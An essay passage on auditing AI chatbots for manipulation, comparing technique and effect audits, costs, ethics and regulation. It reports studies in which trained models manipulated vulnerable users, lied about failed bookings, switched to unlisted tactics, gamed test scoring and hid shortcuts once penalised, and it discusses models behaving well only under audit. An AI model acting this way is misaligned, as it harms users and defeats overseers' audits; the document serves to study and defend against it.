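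In the US, enforcement has changed at least one major subscription service. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 for enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to leave. According to the complaint, cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages, in a process Amazon called "Iliad" internally. The FTC said Amazon had simplified the process shortly before the lawsuit, under pressure from the investigation. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling easy.

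The FTC had also written a rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The FTC still brought individual cases under existing law, including the one against Cleo AI. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so the Amazon case shows that enforcement can change one company's design, but it doesn't show that other companies followed.

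Cancellation is also easier to audit by its effects than most forms of persuasion, because someone who starts to cancel has already shown what they want. Suppose 1,000 customers start cancelling and 600 finish. If a redesign raises that number to 900, it has probably removed an obstacle. If the company cuts six clicks to two and the number stays at 600, the auditor should look at what the remaining screens tell people, and ask those who stayed whether they meant to stay.

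## What happens when an AI system is trained to pass the audit

Training can produce a replacement for a banned tactic even if no designer is looking for one, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If a company rewards the budgeting chatbot for selling subscriptions and for avoiding listed tactics, training will favour any unlisted tactic that sells subscriptions. Ryanair similarly found another way to make insurance hard to refuse after the EU outlawed pre-ticked boxes.

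### Goodhart's law and the problem of paying teachers by test scores

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of the budgeting chatbot and releases the one with the best audit score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. The expected improvement in real quality, also in standard deviations, is smaller:

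expected real improvement = correlation between score and real quality × improvement in score

If the correlation is 0.5, the chosen version is only about 0.9 standard deviations better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing by score still helps. Training can do more damage because it can raise the score in ways unrelated to real quality, which lowers the correlation.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines a similar problem in employment. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

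Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. When the measurement is exact, their formula for the best reward reduces to:

best reward for measured work = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × displacement)

Displacement is how much unmeasured work is lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra hour spent on basic skills is worth $30 to the school and an hour spent on creative thinking is worth $40. The best reward for the extra hour on basic skills is $30 minus the value of the creative work it displaces. If it displaces none, the school should pay the full $30. If it displaces half an hour, the best reward is $10. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$10, and the school should pay a fixed wage and ignore the test scores.

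For a chatbot, avoiding the listed tactics is like a teacher covering the basic skills on the test, and avoiding every other kind of manipulation is like teaching creative thinking. A model has limited room in a reply and its users have limited patience, though it doesn't get tired as a teacher does.

### Ten persuasive sentences

Suppose the budgeting chatbot has room for ten persuasive sentences in a conversation. A listed tactic, such as a false deadline, raises a user's rating of the paid plan by 2 points per sentence. An unlisted one, such as a lukewarm remark about the free spreadsheet, raises it by 1.6. If training rewards only the final rating, the chatbot will use the listed tactic ten times and raise the rating by 20 points. If the company then bans that tactic, the chatbot will switch to the unlisted one and raise the rating by 16.

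The technique score falls from ten listed sentences to zero, while 80% of the influence remains. When tactics compete for the same space, that share depends only on how good the best substitute is:

share of influence that remains = effect of the unlisted tactic ÷ effect of the listed tactic

If the best substitute moved users by only 0.2 points per sentence, the same ban would remove 90% of the influence.

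The ban also works better if the tactics don't compete for space. Suppose the chatbot can write as much as it likes, but each tactic stops working after five sentences. Before the ban, it uses each tactic five times and moves users by 10 + 8, or 18 points. After the ban, it moves them by only 8, because it was already using the unlisted tactic as often as was useful. Tactics can also support each other. If the lukewarm remarks work mainly on users who are rushing to meet a false deadline, banning the deadline also makes the remarks less effective.

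The technique score is zero after the ban in all of these cases. A developer could tell which one has occurred by training two copies of the chatbot, penalising the listed tactic in only one, and comparing their effects on randomly assigned users. Someone would also have to read the conversations. If the chatbot has replaced the false deadline with a clear explanation of overdraft fees, the remaining 16 points of influence may be what the regulator wanted.

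### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this kind of substitution in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots, mainly Llama 3 8B, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. These users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or opinions on politics.

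The original model behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage self-destructive behaviour in users who wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In another experiment, on emotional support, the researchers made only a minority do so, and gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer said these users were gullible.

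An auditor can't solve this problem just by collecting more conversations. If the model manipulates all of the 2% of users who are vulnerable and nobody else, its propensity to manipulate is 2%. But if none of the auditor's test users shows signs of vulnerability, the measured rate will be zero whether there are 100 test conversations or 100,000.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, another language model removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is a real case of the substitution in the ten-sentence example, since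 the new tactic also avoided a bad rating and the filter was less likely to catch it.

The other remedy was to mix in standard safety training examples. In the emotional support conversations, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on safety tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

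Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's results were no different from the original's. The researchers hadn't trained the model to pass these tests, which probably missed the harm because they didn't contain the situations that triggered it. When shown conversations like those used in training, LLM judges recognised the more blatant harm but were less reliable on the subtler steering.

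The experiments used simulated users instead of real people, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. They describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was unstable and didn't make the harm significantly worse. The study therefore shows what a model can learn if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do.

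### Training for ratings, sales, votes and engagement

Later work has shown that models can also exploit the approval of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn the "Love" reactions that users can leave on a message. Its live test randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The more weight training gave to predicted Love reactions, the more Love reactions a version received. But the most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. This was less dangerous than the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations or the flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw from GPT-4o.

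El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested other commercial and political goals. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who compared pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning ones. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for five problems, with these results for that version:

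| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

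Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. This is a success for technique audits, because a check for listed problems detected the harm that training caused. It probably helped that the check was not part of the training reward.

Most of the increases were small, however. In a test of 1,024 products, the number of misleading sales pitches from Qwen rose from about 9 to 13. Qwen won only 50.5% of sales comparisons against its untrained version, so the extra false claims can't have helped it much. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

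The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract but come from two versions of Llama trained in different ways. The version with the 6.3-point gain in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before.

El and Zou also checked their sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). So the improvement carried over from simulated customers to real people, at least in their stated preferences. In this check, El and Zou didn't test whether false claims were the reason people preferred the trained model's descriptions.

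*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one kind of fine-tuning, on examples graded for deception, made models' lies succeed more often but had no clear effect on how often they lied when they had an incentive to. An auditor who only counted lies would have missed the change. But the researchers measured success and frequency in different sets of dialogues, and tested only a few models. They also found that training a model to favour the company didn't significantly increase deception, so commercial training doesn't always have the effect that El and Zou observed.

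Some of the newest models seem to game tests much less often than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI safety firm Gray Swan found GPT-6.2 Astra gaming the scoring in 0.8% of test scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios involved tasks such as freeing up storage space, not persuasion. Still, such a large gap suggests that training a capable model doesn't have to produce gaming.

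### How training can exploit an effect audit

An effect audit can catch unlisted tactics, but a company or a training process can also optimise for it. For example, a thumbs-up records one effect on the user, that she liked the reply, and training on such ratings has produced flattery, false reports of success and unnecessary goodbyes. Better effect measures are harder to exploit, but each still covers only particular outcomes, a limited period and a limited group of people.

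The choice of outcome matters most. Suppose a regulator adopts Willis's idea of testing customers' understanding, and requires 90% of the budgeting chatbot's new subscribers to answer three questions about the plan correctly. If the company trains the chatbot on the results, the chatbot will become very good at teaching those three facts, but users may still not know that the free version would be enough for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test, which can raise scores without anyone learning more.

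A fixed time window creates a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of a model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each publicly released version on randomly selected users for seven days. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These are large experiments on real users, but they favour models that people enjoy for a week. A seven-day test would have missed most of the attachment that grew during Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

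If an auditor checks users' bank balances after 30 days, a chatbot could also learn to look helpful by recommending that users put off bills. Their balances would be higher during the audit, and the late fees would arrive after it ended.

An audit can also leave out the people a system harms. The model that manipulated 2% of its users would look safe in an experiment whose participants were all confident and independent. This can happen even if the company is honest, because researchers often have good ethical reasons to exclude people in crisis.

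Finally, test conversations may differ noticeably from ordinary ones. If a developer rewards good behaviour only in conversations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those. Williams and colleagues compare their model's targeted manipulation to a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues. Their model developed this behaviour without anybody planting it. A model could plausibly learn to respond similarly to signs of an audit, although their experiments didn't test this. Auditors can reduce the risk by making tests closely resemble normal use, or by studying real conversations.

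### Defences

**Undisclosed test items** stop a developer from training directly on the test. A regulator can publish its rules so that companies know what is forbidden, but keep its test conversations secret. However, each time a developer submits a version and receives a score, it learns something about the test. A developer who submits 20 versions and releases the highest-scoring one also benefits from luck. An auditor can limit the number of submissions, report only a pass or a fail, and regularly replace the test items.

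Secrecy doesn't help if the test covers the wrong situations, as the existing tests probably did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Broad categories make substitution harder. A ban on all misleading comparisons and false pressure would cover both tactics in the ten-sentence example. If the chatbot filled all ten sentences with honest explanation instead, and each raised ratings by 1 point, its influence would fall to 10 points. But if the category is so vague that the judge also flags honest explanations, training will make the chatbot less informative.

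Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) warns that definitions of manipulation that combine many features are hard to turn into design rules because the features can conflict. For example, making influence more transparent may not be the best way to prevent harm. Williams and colleagues' broad filters looked for harmful behaviour in general, but the model still learned steering that they missed. How well a broad category works therefore depends on the person or model that applies it.

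**Changing which outcomes are measured** makes it risky to neglect any one of them. After training, the auditor can randomly choose which outcomes to measure, for how long, and among which users. Suppose each audit covers three of ten outcomes, and the chatbot does well on nine of them by doing badly on the tenth. The auditor has a 30% chance of measuring the tenth in any one audit, and a 76% chance of measuring it at least once in four audits.

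Another good reason to vary the conditions is that a model can pass in one setting and fail in another without having learned to game either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, and that different models manipulate in different contexts. When a model could gain by misrepresenting its future actions, it manipulated more if the rewards were higher and the user was more permissive. When it could gain by distorting facts, the difficulty of the manipulation mattered more. But changing the audit makes results from different years hard to compare, so an auditor should measure at least a few of the same outcomes each time.

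**Keeping audit measures out of training** preserves an independent check. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a partial version. Meta used one model of people's preferences to guide reinforcement learning and added a second when evaluating the results, partly to limit gaming. But both models started from the same version of Llama and learned from the same preference data, so they may share many errors. An evaluation based on different people or a different kind of outcome would be more independent.

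Penalising a warning sign can also make it less useful. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a training run in which penalising openly stated shortcuts made a model mention them less often, but this drop did not show that it took fewer shortcuts.

Keeping every measure of manipulation out of training would be too strict, though. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* found that training aimed at honesty significantly reduced deception, and a developer shouldn't give that up. A sensible compromise is to train on some measures and reserve others for the audit. The reserved measures stay independent only if the developer doesn't use them to choose between versions or keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes, because that is optimising for the audit by hand.

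None of these defences removes the chatbot's incentive to manipulate users, because the company still rewards it for sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. If the budgeting company left subscriptions out of the training reward, the chatbot would get no reward for the false deadline or the lukewarm remark about the spreadsheet. The company would also have to leave out substitutes for sales, such as how often users click on the upgrade page.

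The company would still want to sell its plan. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Sales are easier to measure than good advice, so the company could promote the plan on a clearly labelled sales page and train the chatbot only to give good advice. The company would probably sell fewer subscriptions this way, and the chatbot could still learn to flatter users if their ratings were part of its reward.

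A developer might not know which reward causes a manipulative habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works for manipulation, a developer could change the reward that causes the habit and would have less need to ban tactics one by one.

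## Cost, ethics, access and combined audits

Technique audits are much cheaper than effect audits and quicker to repeat after a model update. Outsiders can also run them more easily, because anyone with access to a chatbot can collect its replies, while a study of its real customers needs help from the company that runs it.

### What each audit costs

The table below gives rough estimates for auditing one chatbot. The study sizes come from or resemble published work, but the wages, staff time and model prices are assumptions:

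- The benchmark run uses 660 prompts and three LLM judges, like DarkBench. To check the judges, two people each label 1,800 replies, at a minute per reply and $30 an hour.
- The experiment has 2,000 participants, who each spend 25 minutes at $12 an hour. Half of them chat about something unrelated.
- The trial also has 2,000 participants, about as many as Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Each completes 20 ten-minute sessions in four weeks and spends another hour on surveys.
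- A recruitment company adds a third to participants' pay.
- Models cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $25 per million written. A conversation uses 25,000 and 3,000 of these, or 20 cents' worth, and a judge's verdict uses 2,000 and 200.
- Staff cost $2,500 a week.

| Estimated cost | Benchmark run | Experiment | Four-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | $35 | $400 | $8,000 |
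| Labellers or participants | $1,800 | $13,300 | $138,700 |
| Staff | $2,500 (1 week) | $20,000 (8 weeks) | $65,000 (26 weeks) |
| Total | $4,300 | $33,700 | $211,700 |
| Repeat after a model update, before staff costs | $35 | $13,700 | $146,700 |

On these assumptions, the experiment costs about eight times as much as the benchmark run, and the trial costs almost 50 times as much. The $35 repeat relies on the judges making the same mistakes with the new model as with the old one, which the auditor should check on a small sample.

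Participants' pay could change the trial's cost a lot. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI, and at that rate the trial would cost about $435,000 before staff costs. Detecting small effects is also expensive. Even a single-session study needs nearly 30,000 people to detect a rise in subscriptions from 10% to 11%, which would cost about $206,000 in pay and model use.

Effect audits also need more kinds of expertise. A technique auditor must write clear definitions and know how to check a judge. An effect auditor needs a statistician, software to assign people at random, someone to help participants who become upset, and usually ethical approval. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had ethical approval from committees at Oxford and MIT and from a board at the UK AI Security Institute.

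### Harm that researchers may not cause

An effect auditor can't expose people to serious danger to measure the harm. For example, no ethics committee should let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide. Experimental evidence is therefore scarcest for the most serious harms, and a technique audit may have to be enough. Transcripts that show a chatbot encouraging suicide are sufficient reason to fix it without a trial.

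Researchers can study milder harm if participants agree to it and the researchers try to undo it afterwards. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), another account of Costello and colleagues' experiments, describes two safeguards besides the corrections at the end. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Shi and colleagues told their interviewees that some chatbot replies might be misleading or emotionally manipulative, and let them skip any scenario, though nobody skipped one.

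Such warnings can make participants more guarded than ordinary users, which may lead an auditor to underestimate a chatbot's influence. Researchers sometimes withhold part of the explanation until the study ends. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants consented to a study with potentially contentious content but learned only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

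If a company's chatbot already uses guilt to persuade users, the company can run a trial that removes the guilt for a random half of them, which exposes no one to extra pressure. This trial is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the guilt does harm. The company should decide beforehand what evidence of harm would be enough, and once it has that evidence, it should stop the trial and remove the guilt for everyone.

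### The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their knowledge. They used r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The deltas gave the researchers a ready-made measure of influence.

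*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, the researchers' system generated sixteen candidate replies, used an LLM judge to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, others were tailored to the post's author, and others came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

Another model read the author's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to tailor a reply. Its instructions falsely said that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The AI accounts also invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's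 *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports draft results in which tailored replies succeeded 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. But the same article reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, so the higher rates probably leave out many of the comments. The comparison with humans is also loose, because ordinary commenters choose which posts to answer and don't pick the best of sixteen drafts.

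The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. The forum's moderators later complained that the researchers had also switched to personalised arguments without another ethics review.

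The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users about it on April 26. The researchers argue in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

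Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and refused to block publication. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before such experiments.

Research without consent can be acceptable, and in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives five conditions for it. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the loss of consent. Researchers should also get permission from whoever looks after the community, and tell participants as soon as possible so that they can withdraw their data. Hurst thinks posing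 as a trauma therapist probably made the study too risky to meet the first condition, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer.

The condition about permission was the easiest to meet. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators, who had helped other researchers before. The moderators might well have refused, but that wasn't a good reason not to ask.

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, so Jaidka and Ahmed could later run a technique audit on 1,532 of them. An LLM judge labeled 42.9% as containing a first-person claim to an identity and 74.8% as referring to outside sources. The archive doesn't record which of the three versions wrote each comment, so they couldn't compare the versions' techniques. A false identity is also hard to spot from the text alone. People often write "As a Black man" on forums, so an auditor would have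 to know that an AI wrote the comment to tell that the claim is false.

### Who can obtain the data

An outside auditor can pay volunteers to use a public chatbot, but only the company can randomly assign its customers to different versions and follow them for months. The company therefore controls much of the best evidence about its own product. It can choose a baseline that makes the product look good, stop measuring early or publish only favorable results.

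Suppose a chatbot is harmful and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A company that runs four tests has a 59% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, and could publish only that one. Hiding the other results would be much harder if the company had to register every test in advance and give an independent auditor the data regardless of the outcome.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for research on "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. Researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, or ask a national regulator to vet them for access to internal data.

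Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025, but the process has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

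In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on the first day for TikTok data about paid political content. The Irish regulator rejected their application about 80 working days later, failing it on five of seven counts, including data security and independence from commercial interests. Although they worked full time at universities, they couldn't prove that they were eligible because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

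On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so Article 40 will apply to it from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It isn't yet clear how far the rules will apply to ordinary chats. Article 40 covers data that a company already holds, so researchers might be able to request the results of an old A/B test but can't require the company to run a new one. Article 40 wouldn't apply to a small budgeting chatbot.

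### What regulators need as evidence

Even researchers who get the data may not produce evidence that a regulator can use. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026), nine practitioners in and around EU regulation, including staff of consumer protection and data protection agencies, discussed tools that detect dark patterns automatically.

Investigators already use a lot of software, mostly early in an investigation. It collects pages from thousands of websites, records time-stamped screenshots and videos, measures the contrast between buttons, and compares contract clauses with ones that courts have rejected. One consumer protection official also uses surveys and tests of people's bodily reactions, such as stress, to judge whether an interface is manipulative. These methods are closer to an effect audit than the expert checks that most enforcement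 seems to rely on.

Practitioners had mixed opinions of language models. One found it very hard to take their output at face value, and others worried that the models might invent findings and that courts might not accept the evidence. But another was surprised when a language model found more potential dark patterns than the agency's staff had, and thought many of its suggestions were worth following up.

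The practitioners mainly wanted evidence that a company couldn't successfully challenge. To produce it, they need to record when and how they collected the evidence, let outsiders check the method, and have a person decide whether a design breaks a specific law. Many academic tools don't record timestamps, and few connect the patterns they find to legal violations. A web page also doesn't show whether a claim like "only two left" is true, so an investigator has to get the stock records from the company.

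Detecting more violations wouldn't necessarily lead to more enforcement, because agencies can pursue very few cases. One practitioner said they "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Agencies may also have to show that they chose their targets fairly, and not just because one kind of violation was easy to detect.

Experiments face a different obstacle in court. Gunawan and colleagues cite guidance from Estonia's Supreme Court that treats numerical data as illustrative material. In the US, expert witnesses usually present scientific evidence, and judges look closely at whether their methods are reliable. Auditors who hope to support a legal case should therefore save the full conversations, the model version and the analysis plan, whichever kind of audit they run.

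### Screening for techniques, then testing effects

Because benchmark runs are cheap, an auditor could screen many chatbots for listed techniques and then run experiments on those that use them most. But an auditor who tests only the flagged chatbots will not find those that influence users without relying much on the listed techniques. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which occurs when only patients who screen positive get the more accurate test.

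Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 chatbots, then runs experiments on 40 flagged ones and 40 unflagged ones, all chosen at random:

| Screening result | Chatbots | Tested | Harmful among those tested | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 4 | 80 |

The list flagged about 100 of 180 harmful chatbots, or 56%. If the auditor had tested only flagged chatbots, they would have learned that half the flags were right, but nothing about the 80 harmful chatbots that passed. The estimate of 80 is much better than none, but it is very uncertain, because 4 harmful chatbots out of 40 is compatible with a true total of anywhere from about 20 to 190.

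The auditor has to choose the unflagged chatbots at random, because choosing the ones with the most complaints would miss tactics that users don't notice. The 80 experiments would cost about $2.7 million at $33,700 each, compared with $34 million for testing every chatbot.

### Adding to the list

Experiments on unflagged chatbots can also improve the list. Suppose one of the four harmful ones greatly increases subscriptions to a plan that most of its users don't need. The auditor reads its conversations and notices that it undersells free alternatives. This may not be what increases subscriptions, so the auditor runs a second experiment in which another model rewrites the descriptions of those alternatives fairly for a random half of participants.

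If subscriptions fall, the half-hearted descriptions belong on the list, and the auditor can cheaply check the other 999 chatbots for them. If subscriptions stay the same, something else caused the increase. Without the second experiment, the auditor could add harmless behaviors to the list just because manipulative chatbots happen to share them.

### Making the company prove that a technique is harmless

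A regulator could also shift the burden of proof to the company when an auditor finds a listed technique. If the auditor found guilt trips in the budgeting chatbot's replies, the company would have to show that they don't affect users' decisions. Willis's proposed presumption works similarly, but it starts from customers' false beliefs instead of a tactic.

The regulator shouldn't clear the guilt trips just because a test finds no statistically significant effect. Suppose the company tests 200 people per group, and 12% subscribe with the guilt trips and 10% without them. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points, so the guilt trips could still be raising subscriptions by around 8 points. The regulator should instead choose the largest effect it would tolerate and require the company to rule out anything bigger. Ruling out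 a rise of 2 points would take about 3,500 people per group and cost roughly $48,000 before staff, so many companies would probably drop the guilt trips.

When a tactic is rare, most of an LLM judge's flags can be false, so a person should confirm that the technique is present before the burden shifts. Shifting the burden also makes sense only for techniques that are objectionable because of their effects, not for ones that are wrong in themselves.

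### Monitoring after release

Because trials can miss side effects, medicines regulators continue to collect reports of suspected harm from doctors and patients after they approve a drug, and investigate when a pattern appears. A regulator could do the same for chatbots, using incident reports to decide what to test and randomised holdouts to find out whether the chatbot causes the kinds of harm reported.

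The comparison with medicines is limited because a chatbot, unlike a pill, can change with every update. Patients usually notice a rash, but users often miss flattery, so a regulator can't rely on reports alone. A practical schedule would be to run the benchmark after every update, and an experiment whenever its results change noticeably or a serious report comes in. The auditor should also run an experiment after a random tenth of the updates that look harmless, for the same reason as testing unflagged chatbots.

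Monitoring can also catch companies that bring back a banned technique. Some practitioners in Rossi and Parkin's study already revisit websites after enforcement for this reason.

### Predicting changes of mind

Models that predict how a conversation will change someone's beliefs could be a cheap step between a benchmark and an experiment, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the experiment. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used discussions from r/changemyview and found systematic differences between how language models and people update their beliefs. It warns against substituting models' judgments for people's responses without careful validation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* builds a simulated person for an AI to persuade. Its code and data are public, so an auditor could compare the simulation with real users before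 relying on it.

An auditor can still combine predictions for a large group with real answers from a small random sample of it:

corrected average = average predicted change for everyone + average of (real change − predicted change) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts an average change of 6 points across 10,000 users. In a random sample of 1,000 who answer a survey, the real change is on average 2 points smaller than predicted, so the corrected average is 4 points. This correction works even if the model is biased, but it saves money only if the model is accurate. With predictions as accurate as those in Shen and colleagues' study, the auditor would need only about 17% fewer surveys.

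Predictions might be more useful for deciding which chatbots to test first. The auditor would still have to run experiments on some chatbots that the model predicts are harmless, because the model, like a list of techniques, misses some kinds of harm.
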